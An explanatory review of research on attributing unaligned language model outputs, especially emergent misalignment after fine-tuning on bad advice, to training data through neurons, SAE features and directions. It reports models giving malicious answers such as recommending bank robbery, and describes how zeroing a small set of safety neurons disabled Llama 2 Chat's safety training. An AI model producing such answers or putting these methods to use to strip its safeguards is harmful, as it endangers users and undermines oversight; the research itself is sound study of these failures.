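# Attributing unaligned language model behaviour to training data through neuron-level analysis

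## What it means to trace an output to training data through neurons

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training has adjusted to fit a large body of text. When a model insults a user or recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, its developers want to know which part of that text is responsible. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. One proposed method is to find the neurons that produced the unwanted text, then find the training documents that shaped those neurons.

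Developers train a model in stages, using different data for each. During pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with answers, so that the network responds like an assistant instead of continuing the text as a web page would. Preference training then makes the kinds of answers that people or another model rated higher more likely. Actual pipelines have more steps. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B, which went through pre-training, mid-training, training on long texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, in that order. Anyone who has a model's weights can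 also fine-tune it further.

Unaligned output here means toxic text, harmful advice, false claims and deception. A reader can usually recognise toxic text or harmful advice on sight, and can check a false claim against a source. Deception is harder to identify because it depends on what information the model had. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, suggests one workable definition: false statements that earn the model more reward while it has access to the correct information.

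### A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on 5,400 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the answers, and a filter removed any that were overtly harmful or flagged by safety classifiers. The team then asked the models open-ended questions outside medicine. Another language model judged between 21% and 35% of the answers to be coherent but misaligned, depending on which model gave them. When the team instead fine-tuned the models on sound medical answers, three never gave misaligned answers and the fourth did so 0.42% of the time.

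According to *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models with this kind of training give fluent, on-topic but bad answers about relationships, gender roles and lifestyle. Similarly, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

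Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and got malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues found the same effect after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes it from a jailbreak because the model can still refuse direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse.

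The medical model is a good test for attribution because its fine-tuning data looks so unlike its behaviour. A search of the medical answers for hostility would probably turn up very little. The leading explanation is that pre-training forms persona features, internal units associated with a character such as a villain, and fine-tuning amplifies them. If that is right, the behaviour stems from both the medical examples and some of the pre-training documents.

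### Neurons, features and directions

These language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the model computes the next token from the final sum. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's vector at a time. A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP.

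Llama 3, Qwen3, Mistral and many other current models use a gated MLP known as SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted variant. Neuron i in such an MLP has three weight vectors: a gate vector g_i, an input vector u_i and an output vector w_i. With x standing for the residual stream after a normalising step, the neuron's activation is

a_i = SiLU(g_i·x) (u_i·x)

and the neuron adds a_i w_i to the residual stream. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. Suppose g_i·x is 3 and u_i·x is −2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts 5.7 copies of w_i. If g_i·x were −6 instead, the activation would be about 0.03 and the neuron would add next to nothing.

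*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains that in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the vector w_i is the same for every input and only the number a_i changes. Neurons are appealing largely because this one number captures everything a neuron did at a given token. A researcher can set it to zero, or to its average, and see how the output changes (an ablation). A neuron's three vectors are also ordinary model weights, so a researcher can calculate how training on an example would change them.

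The drawback of using neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One possible explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount how this led much of the field to switch from neurons to learned units, a move they think was too hasty.

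The main learned unit is the SAE feature. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector h as a sum of a few components:

h ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Here b is a constant vector, d_j is a fixed vector for feature j, and f_j is that feature's activation. At any given token, nearly all features have zero activation. For Llama 3.1 8B, Vetter and colleagues used an SAE with about 131,000 features, 64 of which are active at once. That is 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

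A direction is any vector v in activation space, and its activation on a text is the dot product v·h. One way to get a direction for malice is to subtract the model's average activation on ordinary answers from its average on malicious ones. The vectors w_i and d_j are directions too, and the units differ in where their vectors come from. A neuron's vector is part of the model, an SAE feature's vector is learned by training a second network, and a difference of averages depends on which texts the researcher picked. Most successful data attribution so far has used features or directions, so a result about "units" may not be about neurons.

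### From output to unit, and from unit to data

Tracing an output to training data through a unit means linking the output to the unit, then the unit to the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) describes a procedure for doing this with neurons, attention heads or SAE features. A researcher locates the unit that performs some function, then scores training examples with influence functions, which are gradient-based estimates of what would change if an example had slightly more weight in training. The researcher then checks the scores by retraining the model with the high-scoring examples removed or duplicated. The paper's retraining experiments dealt with attention heads in models of up to 160 million parameters, so they leave open whether the procedure can explain hostile behaviour in a chatbot.

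For the medical model, Vetter and colleagues built the first link by comparing SAE features in the harmful and the sound fine-tunes. They then steered with the features that had shifted, adding multiples of their vectors to the residual stream to see whether misaligned answers became more or less common. For the second link, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated those features.

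The second link, from feature to training documents, is weaker than the first, from feature to behaviour. Steering involves changing the model and observing the result, whereas ranking documents by activation only finds ones that resemble what a feature responds to. The team acknowledges that this does not show the model learned the feature from such documents. The documents came from an open corpus that stands in for the models' own pre-training data, which is not public.

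Some documents may strengthen a unit, and that unit may affect the model's answers, without the answers depending on the documents. The effect at each step might be so small, or so many other units might have the same effect, that removing the documents would leave the answers unchanged. Ruling this out requires testing the whole path from documents to answers at once.

### The counterfactual standard

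Data caused a behaviour if training without that data would have made the behaviour rarer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, put the idea in a formula:

influence = E[B(model after the changed training) − B(model as trained)]

B is a measure of the behaviour and E is an average over the randomness in training and testing. The formula has no definite value until someone chooses the measure, the change to the data and the retraining method. For the medical model, B could be the misalignment rate, and retraining could start from the model as it was before fine-tuning. The change could be to delete the medical answers or to replace them with sound ones, which would measure different effects. These choices can affect the results. Li and colleagues studied a small image classifier, where they could compute the effects accurately, and found that removing an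 example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of which examples mattered.

The average is taken over training runs because random starting weights and the random order of examples make two runs on the same data produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore argue for comparing whole distributions of models. An example can change how much the outcome varies between runs while hardly changing its average.

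By this standard, the medical data as a whole clearly caused the misalignment. Replacing it with sound answers reduces the misalignment rate to almost zero, and although Vetter and colleagues used a single random seed, the gap appears in all four models. The effect of removing only part of a dataset can depend on which part is removed. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice, which gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 random seeds for each condition. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the fifth that their influence scores ranked highest lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the lowest-ranked fifth raised it to almost 55%.

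By the counterfactual standard, then, a random fifth of the data caused almost none of the effect, although the full set caused all of it, because the remaining examples were enough to produce it. The standard understates the influence of small pieces of data whenever other pieces can replace them, which must happen constantly in a pre-training corpus of billions of documents. Compute is the other obstacle in pre-training. Repeating a fine-tune twelve times takes little compute, but testing web documents by adding or removing them during pre-training would have taken more than Vetter and colleagues had.

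### Why go through the model at all

Neurons are not part of the standard. Paulo and colleagues compute influence scores from gradients over all the weights that fine-tuning adjusts, without isolating any particular unit. It is also possible to search the data directly, without using the fine-tuned model, and the same team tried this with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. Removing the fifth of the career advice that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. Every example in that dataset was bad advice, though, and when the team mixed in an equal amount of good advice, filtering by WildGuard did change the rate. A direct search seems to work when the harmful examples stand out from the rest.

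One argument for tracing through a unit is that attribution from a single output tends to return training examples that share its wording. Someone who starts from a hostile remark about marriage may get back other texts about marriage. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single output with a direction for a concept such as "evil", which can cover many phrasings, and looks for the training examples that raise its activation. On four datasets, including one of bad medical advice, filtering by this method changed the "evil" score of Qwen2.5 7B more than the alternatives did. A simplified version, which takes the dot product of each example's activation with the direction, needed 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions.

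In the medical case, a unit also lets one compare pre-training and fine-tuning data on one scale, because the same feature can be measured on a web page and on a medical answer. All of this depends on having the right unit, since a direction that captures sarcasm will lead to the wrong documents when the behaviour is malice.

### Measuring misalignment

Showing that a behaviour became rarer requires a rate. The usual protocol, from Betley and colleagues, samples many answers to each of eight open-ended questions (Vetter and colleagues sample 30 per question, or 240 in all). A judge model, here GPT-4o mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition prevents gibberish from a broken model from being counted as misaligned.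 The 0.42% rate after sound medical training was one answer out of 240.

Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts and a stricter grader, which flags responses that show malicious intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts. Merely expressing a wish for more power does not count.

Gupta and colleagues have several objections to the usual measure. Many studies rely on about 50 questions, and some on fewer than ten. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varies from question to question. This makes the small number of questions a bigger problem, because the rate depends on which ones a study asks. The standard instructions to the judge are also leading, since they include the remark "I am worried it might be harmful".

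When Gupta and colleagues re-scored existing answers, the measured rate of misalignment depended on the scoring method. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 26.9% or 42.0% depending on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. When they weighted the judge's possible scores by their probabilities, the rate was 32.7% either way. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge raised another model's rate from 3.7% to 8.0% on identical answers.

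They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular tastes in art and music produced a misalignment rate of 5.9%, and training on ordinary factual answers with a scatological theme produced 4.5%. A rate of a few per cent may therefore result simply from training on something unusual. Gupta and colleagues recommend reading the rates as relative measures, and would accept a claim about why a behaviour happens only if it is supported by interventions and tests of rival explanations.

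The medical result holds up fairly well against these concerns. The harmful and sound fine-tunes were tested with the same questions, judge and thresholds, and the lowest rate among the harmful ones, 21%, is more than three times the rate from the odd but harmless data. Vetter and colleagues also cite a study with the same judging set-up in which the judge agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 93% of answers. The medical result rests on only eight questions, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a test of a medical fine-tune on 168 prompts from outside its training domain, with eight answers to each. By that study's own criterion, 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%) were misaligned, which is about what one would expect from the results on the eight questions.

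## How the neurons behind an undesired output are found

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, and each neuron has a separate activation at every token. Switching them off one at a time to see which ones affect the output would take hundreds of thousands of runs for a single prompt. Researchers instead score every neuron with a method that needs little compute, then intervene on the highest-ranking ones to check that the output changes. The score can come from a neuron's output vector, from a gradient, or from a comparison of two models.

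### Reading a neuron's output vector

A neuron's output vector is the same for every input, so researchers can study what it does without running the prompt that led to the undesired output. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) does this for toxicity in GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with 98,304 neurons.

They began with a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Their data was a public set of 561,808 comments with labels for toxicity. For each comment they averaged the last layer's residual stream over all the tokens, and they trained a single vector p to separate the toxic averages from the rest. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then compared p with every neuron's output vector w_i by cosine similarity:

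cos(p, w_i) = (p·w_i) / (|p| |w_i|)

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The team kept the 128 neurons with the highest values.

To see which words these neurons promote, the team took the dot product of each neuron's output vector with the vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model scores possible next tokens in a similar way, by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with each token's vector. Tokens with higher scores, called logits, are more probable. For neuron 770 in layer 19, the top words are mostly obscenities, along with "garbage" and "trash". For neuron 771 in layer 12, they include "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

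Finally, the team tested GPT-2 on 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text from language models. As GPT-2 generated text, they subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's residual stream. Subtracting neuron 770's vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's vector lowered it to 0.245. The most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" changed from an expletive to "work".

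This is better evidence about the vector than about the neuron. The team subtracted the vector whether or not neuron 770 was active, so toxicity could have fallen even on prompts where other neurons had produced the insult. (The toxic vectors also survive preference training almost unchanged, which matters for telling the stages of training apart.)

A list of promoted words does not show whether the model relies on the neuron, either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes a search of four models for neurons and similar directions whose vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. When the researchers had the models judge statements true or false, only one or two directions per model accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Some of the others had no effect, and some pushed towards the wrong answer. In gated MLPs, a neuron's activation can also be negative, in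 which case the neuron suppresses the words at the top of its list.

### Estimating a neuron's contribution with gradients

Gradient methods start from a number that represents the behaviour, such as the logit of an insult minus the logit of a neutral word. The gradient for a neuron is the rate at which this number changes as the neuron's activation changes. Let a be the activation on the prompt in question and b a baseline, which may be zero or the activation on a comparison prompt. The simplest estimate, known as attribution patching, is

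contribution ≈ (a − b) × gradient

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on a prompt that leads the model to output an insult and 0.5 on a similar prompt that does not. If the gradient of the logit difference between the insult and a neutral word is 0.4 per unit of activation, the effect attributed to the neuron is (3.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 1.0 logit. An increase of 1.0 in that difference multiplies the odds of the insult over the neutral word by about 2.7. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron, so the method takes little compute.

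The trouble is that a gradient taken at 3.0 describes the network only near 3.0. Integrated gradients deals with this by moving the activation from b to a in small steps and averaging the gradients along the way:

contribution ≈ (a − b) × average gradient between b and a

If the gradient in the example averages 0.24 over the whole range, the contribution is 2.5 × 0.24 = 0.6 logits, well below the first estimate.

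Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, first used integrated gradients to find what they called knowledge neurons in BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks. For a fact such as the capital of Ireland, they wrote several prompts with the answer missing. They scored each neuron's contribution to the probability of "Dublin" by raising its activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then discarded neurons kept for too few of the prompts, since those might be responding to grammar or to particular words.

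This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, partly because the team adjusted the last filter until the average lay between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the team instead picked neurons only for being highly active, setting them to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%. Critics have disputed whether the neurons store the fact. *Truth Neurons* (2025) extends the same calculation from single facts to truthfulness in general, and covers attention as well as MLP layers.

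Integrated gradients needs a backward pass for every step, and gradients in deep networks can be noisy. RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass. It leaves the model's output unchanged but treats several parts of the network as constants when calculating the gradient. These include the factor that normalises the residual stream, the weights that determine which tokens attention reads from, and the nonlinear part of the SiLU function.

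RelP also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. The gated neuron from the earlier example, with g_i·x = 3 and u_i·x = −2, has an activation of about −5.7. Both factors depend on x, so multiplying the gradient by the input counts the activation twice and gives about −11.4. Halving the gradient corrects this, so the contributions of earlier units add up to the neuron's activation.

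Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, checked the estimates against the effects of replacing activations. They used 100 pairs of sentences such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the right continuation is "Anna". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates' correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement for attention was smaller.

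### Checking the estimate by intervening

A high score is only an estimate of a neuron's effect, so researchers usually check it by changing the neuron's activation and running the model again. Ablation removes the neuron's contribution to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Activation patching replaces the neuron's activation with its value from another run. For example, if copying the value from a prompt that draws an insult into a run on a harmless prompt makes the model produce the insult, then changing that neuron is enough to cause the insult on that prompt.

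*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, notes that patching can mislead because the copied value may not fit its new context, or because several parts of the network may do the same job. It recommends combining patching with ablation, testing on prompts not used in the search, and patching unrelated activations as a control.

Suppose a researcher holds the activation of the neuron with the attributed effect of 1.0 logit at 0.5 on the original prompt, and the logit difference falls by only 0.6. One possible reason for the smaller drop is the curvature already described, since a gradient of 0.4 at the top of the range can average 0.24 across it.

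Another possible reason is that ablating a neuron also changes the activations of later neurons. Some attribution methods count only a neuron's direct effect, which is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with the word's vector. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 1.0 logit, but its output also causes a later neuron to lower the logit by 0.4. Ablating the first neuron removes both effects, so the measured change is 0.6. A gradient through the whole network includes such indirect effects, at least approximately. RelP leaves some of them out because it treats the attention weights as fixed.

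According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, later neurons oppose an earlier neuron even before it is ablated, and ablation only removes what they were opposing. Researchers used to describe the effect as self-repair, as though the network were compensating for damage. Of the 81 later neurons and directions the study could test, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change in the earlier neuron, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. The ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task and the researchers picked these units for their vocabulary.

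The measured effect also depends on the replacement value. In the example, with a constant gradient of 0.4, replacing 3.0 with the average of the two activations, 1.75, would remove 0.5 logits. Replacing it with 0.5 would remove 1.0, and replacing it with zero would remove 1.2. The neuron's activation might never be zero on prompts of this kind, in which case the last result would partly reflect a state the model does not normally enter. Readers therefore need to know the replacement value to interpret an ablation effect.

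### How few neurons are enough

Most behaviours involve many neurons, so researchers usually test a whole set, which they call a circuit. There are two standard measures. Let m be the number that represents the behaviour. Write m(all) for its value in the intact model, m(none) for its value when every neuron is at its average, m(set) for its value when only the chosen neurons keep their own activations, and m(rest) for its value when only the chosen neurons are at their averages. Then

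faithfulness = (m(set) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

If m(all) is 4.0, m(none) is 0, m(set) is 3.8 and m(rest) is 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the neurons outside it should not be able to produce the behaviour. A faithful set can still have a completeness well above 0 if other neurons can also produce the behaviour.

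Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied these measures to subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should continue with "have" and not "has", and m is the difference between the two logits. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. (The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two.)

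Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than this, partly because they used the individual entries of an MLP's output vector, which is the sum of all its neurons' contributions. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that sum, which are neurons in the sense used here, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. Their explanation is that the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but not on the entries of the output vector, and so encourages the model to give individual neurons distinct roles.

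The same team traced how the instruction-tuned version answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high scores, some of which fell into recognisable groups, such as neurons associated with Texas. One neuron in layer 23 seemed to promote naming a capital. When they changed only this neuron's activation, the model's top answer became the state instead of its capital for most of the 50 such questions they tested.

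### Choosing a number for open-ended text

Both of these tasks have a one-word answer, so it is obvious which logits to measure. But a misaligned answer can run to several paragraphs and be worded in many ways. If a model advises someone to stop taking their medication, the harmful meaning comes from the whole sentence rather than any single token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left free-form text to future work partly for this reason.

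One way to find these neurons is to pick a position in the answer and explain what the model is about to write there. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the logits of the five most likely next tokens and uses RelP to find every neuron that contributes at least 0.5% of the total. It then groups neurons with similar effects and has a language model describe each group. On a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice, it found steerable groups of neurons responsible for the behaviour. However, if the five tokens include both the start of a refusal and the start of a harmful answer, a neuron gets equal credit for promoting either.

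A number that covers a whole answer comes closer to the behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* uses the difference

S = q(misaligned answer) − q(aligned answer)

where q is the average log-probability the model gives to each token of a fixed answer. On 50 prompts, fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised S by 0.448 on average. Yet S can be a poor guide to what the model actually writes. On nine test prompts the medical model's average S was −0.009, a very slight preference for the aligned answers, while 38.9% of the answers it wrote itself were misaligned.

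The same study ranks parts of the model by a third measure, the cosine similarity between the residual stream and a misalignment direction. This measure does not depend on exact wording, but the direction is the difference between averages for misaligned and aligned answers, so it may also reflect differences in their style or subject matter.

The most relevant measure is a judge model's rating of freely written answers, but it is unsuitable for ranking hundreds of thousands of neurons because every rating requires new text and a gradient cannot easily pass through the sampling of words. A sensible compromise is to rank with a measure that takes little compute and confirm the results with the judge. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* does this for attention heads, the separate parallel parts of an attention layer. The study ranked heads by the misalignment direction, then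 replaced the contributions of the top five with those of the model before fine-tuning. This reduced the medical model's misalignment rate from 38.9% to 22.9%, while replacing random heads from the same layers gave an average rate of 33.5%.

The advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.2. The effect was much clearer in a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. There, the rate fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, and replacing random heads did not lower it.

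### Contrasting a safer model with a less safe one

Another approach compares two versions of a model, which avoids having to choose a number at the ranking stage. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, then gave each model preference training for harmlessness. Their training method only rescales activations, so every neuron kept its original output vector and could be compared between the two versions.

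To rank the neurons, they had the less safe version answer 200 prompts. They ran both versions over the resulting text and recorded each neuron's activation at every token of the answers. A neuron's change score is the root mean square difference:

change score = √(average of (activation in less safe model − activation in safer model)²)

Using the same text for both versions matters, because otherwise the activations would differ simply because the words did.

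A large change in a neuron's activation may have no effect on safety, so the team tested the top-ranked neurons with a procedure they call dynamic activation patching. At each step, they run the safer model on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons. They then run the less safe model on the same text with those activations copied in, and add the token it picks to the text. Repeating this produces a complete answer from the less safe model, with the chosen neurons behaving as they would in the safer one. A separate model trained to judge harm scores each answer, with lower scores for safer answers.

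Chen and colleagues report that copying in 20,000 neurons restored over 90% of the safer model's performance, while copying in random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The 20,000 make up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the conference version, summarises these shares as about 5%. When the team repeated the training with five random seeds, the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

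The 90% figure somewhat overstates the effect of patching, at least for Gemma. On one set of harmful prompts, patching moved Gemma's cost score from −8.2 to −12.6, compared with −13.6 for the safer model. The patched model reached 93% of the safer model's score but closed only 81% of the gap between the two versions. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it closed about 71% of the gap. For Llama 2, patching closed the whole gap on the first set.

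The team found that the top safety neurons in Llama 2 promote words about food, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing about safety. Reading output vectors would therefore probably have missed these neurons.

### Why two studies found different safety neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, also looked for the neurons that make a model safe, and came to a rather different answer. They worked with models that already had safety training, including Llama 2 7B Chat. For each harmful request x and each neuron, they calculated

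importance = |h without the neuron − h|

where h is the output of the neuron's layer. They kept a neuron if its importance exceeded a threshold on every harmful request in their collection. These neurons amounted to less than 1% of the parameters, and in Llama 2 Chat 77% of them were in attention layers.

Setting about 0.5% of neurons to zero disabled much of the models' safety training. In Llama 2 Chat, the average success rate of harmful requests rose from 4.2% to 87.2%, whereas removing the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. Average accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. Because the team selected the neurons using only harmful requests, they could have picked neurons that matter for every request, but the small loss of accuracy suggests that most of these neurons do not.

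| | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a neuron | A hidden unit in an MLP | A row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention |
| How neurons qualify | Their activations change most with safety training | Removing them changes their layer's output on every harmful request |
| Test | Copying their activations into a less safe model | Setting them to zero in a safety-trained model |
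| Size of the set | 2.9% to 5.7% of MLP neurons | Under 1% of parameters |
| Where they are in Llama 2 | Mostly in later layers | Mostly in attention, with the early layers mattering most |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in definition. Chen and colleagues examined only MLPs, so they could not have found anything in attention. Many of the things Zhao and colleagues call neurons are not neurons in the sense used here, and a percentage of parameters is not comparable with a percentage of MLP neurons.

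The selection rules would select different sets of neurons even within the same MLP. A neuron with a large, constant activation can strongly affect its layer's output without having changed during safety training, so it would meet the second rule but not the first. A neuron that changed a lot during safety training might be active on only some harmful requests, so the second rule would exclude it.

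Breaking a safe model may also require changing far fewer neurons than making an unsafe one safe. It may be enough to remove an early step that the rest depends on, such as recognising that a request is harmful, whereas making a model safe requires enough neurons to produce good answers from beginning to end. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the safety neurons in the first ten layers of Llama 2 Chat made its safety break down almost completely. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, they had to remove nearly all the safety neurons.

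Both sets consist of neurons that help a model refuse or answer safely, not neurons that produce harmful text, so a harmful answer may appear because they are inactive. For a model that gives bad advice after fine-tuning, comparing it with one fine-tuned on sound advice is more useful, and Vetter and colleagues chose their SAE features this way. Applying this method to neurons would require the two models' neurons to remain comparable. Chen and colleagues ensured this with a training method that only rescales activations, and they do not know how full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, would affect their results.

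## Whether single neurons are the right unit

After finding a neuron that pushes a model towards hostile replies, researchers look for the documents that activate it or that shaped it. Those documents will relate to hostility only if the neuron does. In a small language model that Anthropic researchers examined in 2023, one neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a neuron like that caused an insult, a search for the text that activates it would mostly return unrelated pages.

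### Why researchers moved away from neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) collects the observations that turned the field against neurons, each of which would cause a different problem for data attribution. Ranking documents by the activation of a polysemantic neuron mixes unrelated kinds of document, and the mixture depends on how common each kind is. If a neuron activates equally strongly on threats and on Korean text, in a corpus with 1,000 threatening pages and 99,000 Korean ones, about 99 of every 100 pages at the top of the ranking will be Korean, regardless of the neuron's role in the answer under investigation.

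Influence functions should be less affected by this, because a researcher can measure the neuron's activation on the threatening prompt alone. The gradient of that activation with respect to the gate vector g_i is a multiple of x, the normalised residual stream at that point. Training on an example also moves g_i along the example's own x, so the example's effect through g_i depends on how closely its x aligns with the prompt's. Korean pages would get low influence scores if the model represents them very differently from threats.

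Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that explanations of neurons can also change with the dataset. A name taken from a neuron's top texts reflects only the texts in the researcher's collection. A neuron might seem to represent "medication" in a set of patients' questions but "stopping something abruptly" in a set of web pages. Someone who named it from the questions would misunderstand why the web pages ranked highly.

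Facts seem spread over many neurons. If forty neurons each contribute a little to a false claim, the documents that shaped any one of them account for only a small part of it, and retraining without those documents might leave the claim intact. The representation of a concept also seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to pool neurons in different layers that promote the same idea.

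### Superposition as an explanation

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation for it, which Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022 using very small networks. A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three concepts if they may overlap slightly. Place them 120 degrees apart, so that their activations on two neurons are

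A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron now responds to all three concepts. When only A is present, the dot product with each direction is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so a later layer that ignores negative values will read A correctly. When A and B are both present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only if concepts rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so a network could store many more concepts than it has neurons.

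Superposition would make it arbitrary which features share a neuron, and this matters for attribution. Threats and Korean text would share a neuron because they seldom interfere with each other, so the Korean pages would not help explain the threats.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not establish it. A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each concept its own. One example, from *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, is a set of concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. With two neurons and two concepts in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts.

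### Cammarata's argument that the evidence was misread

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation even for the networks that had made it popular. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

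Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. After architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things, which superposition would predict.

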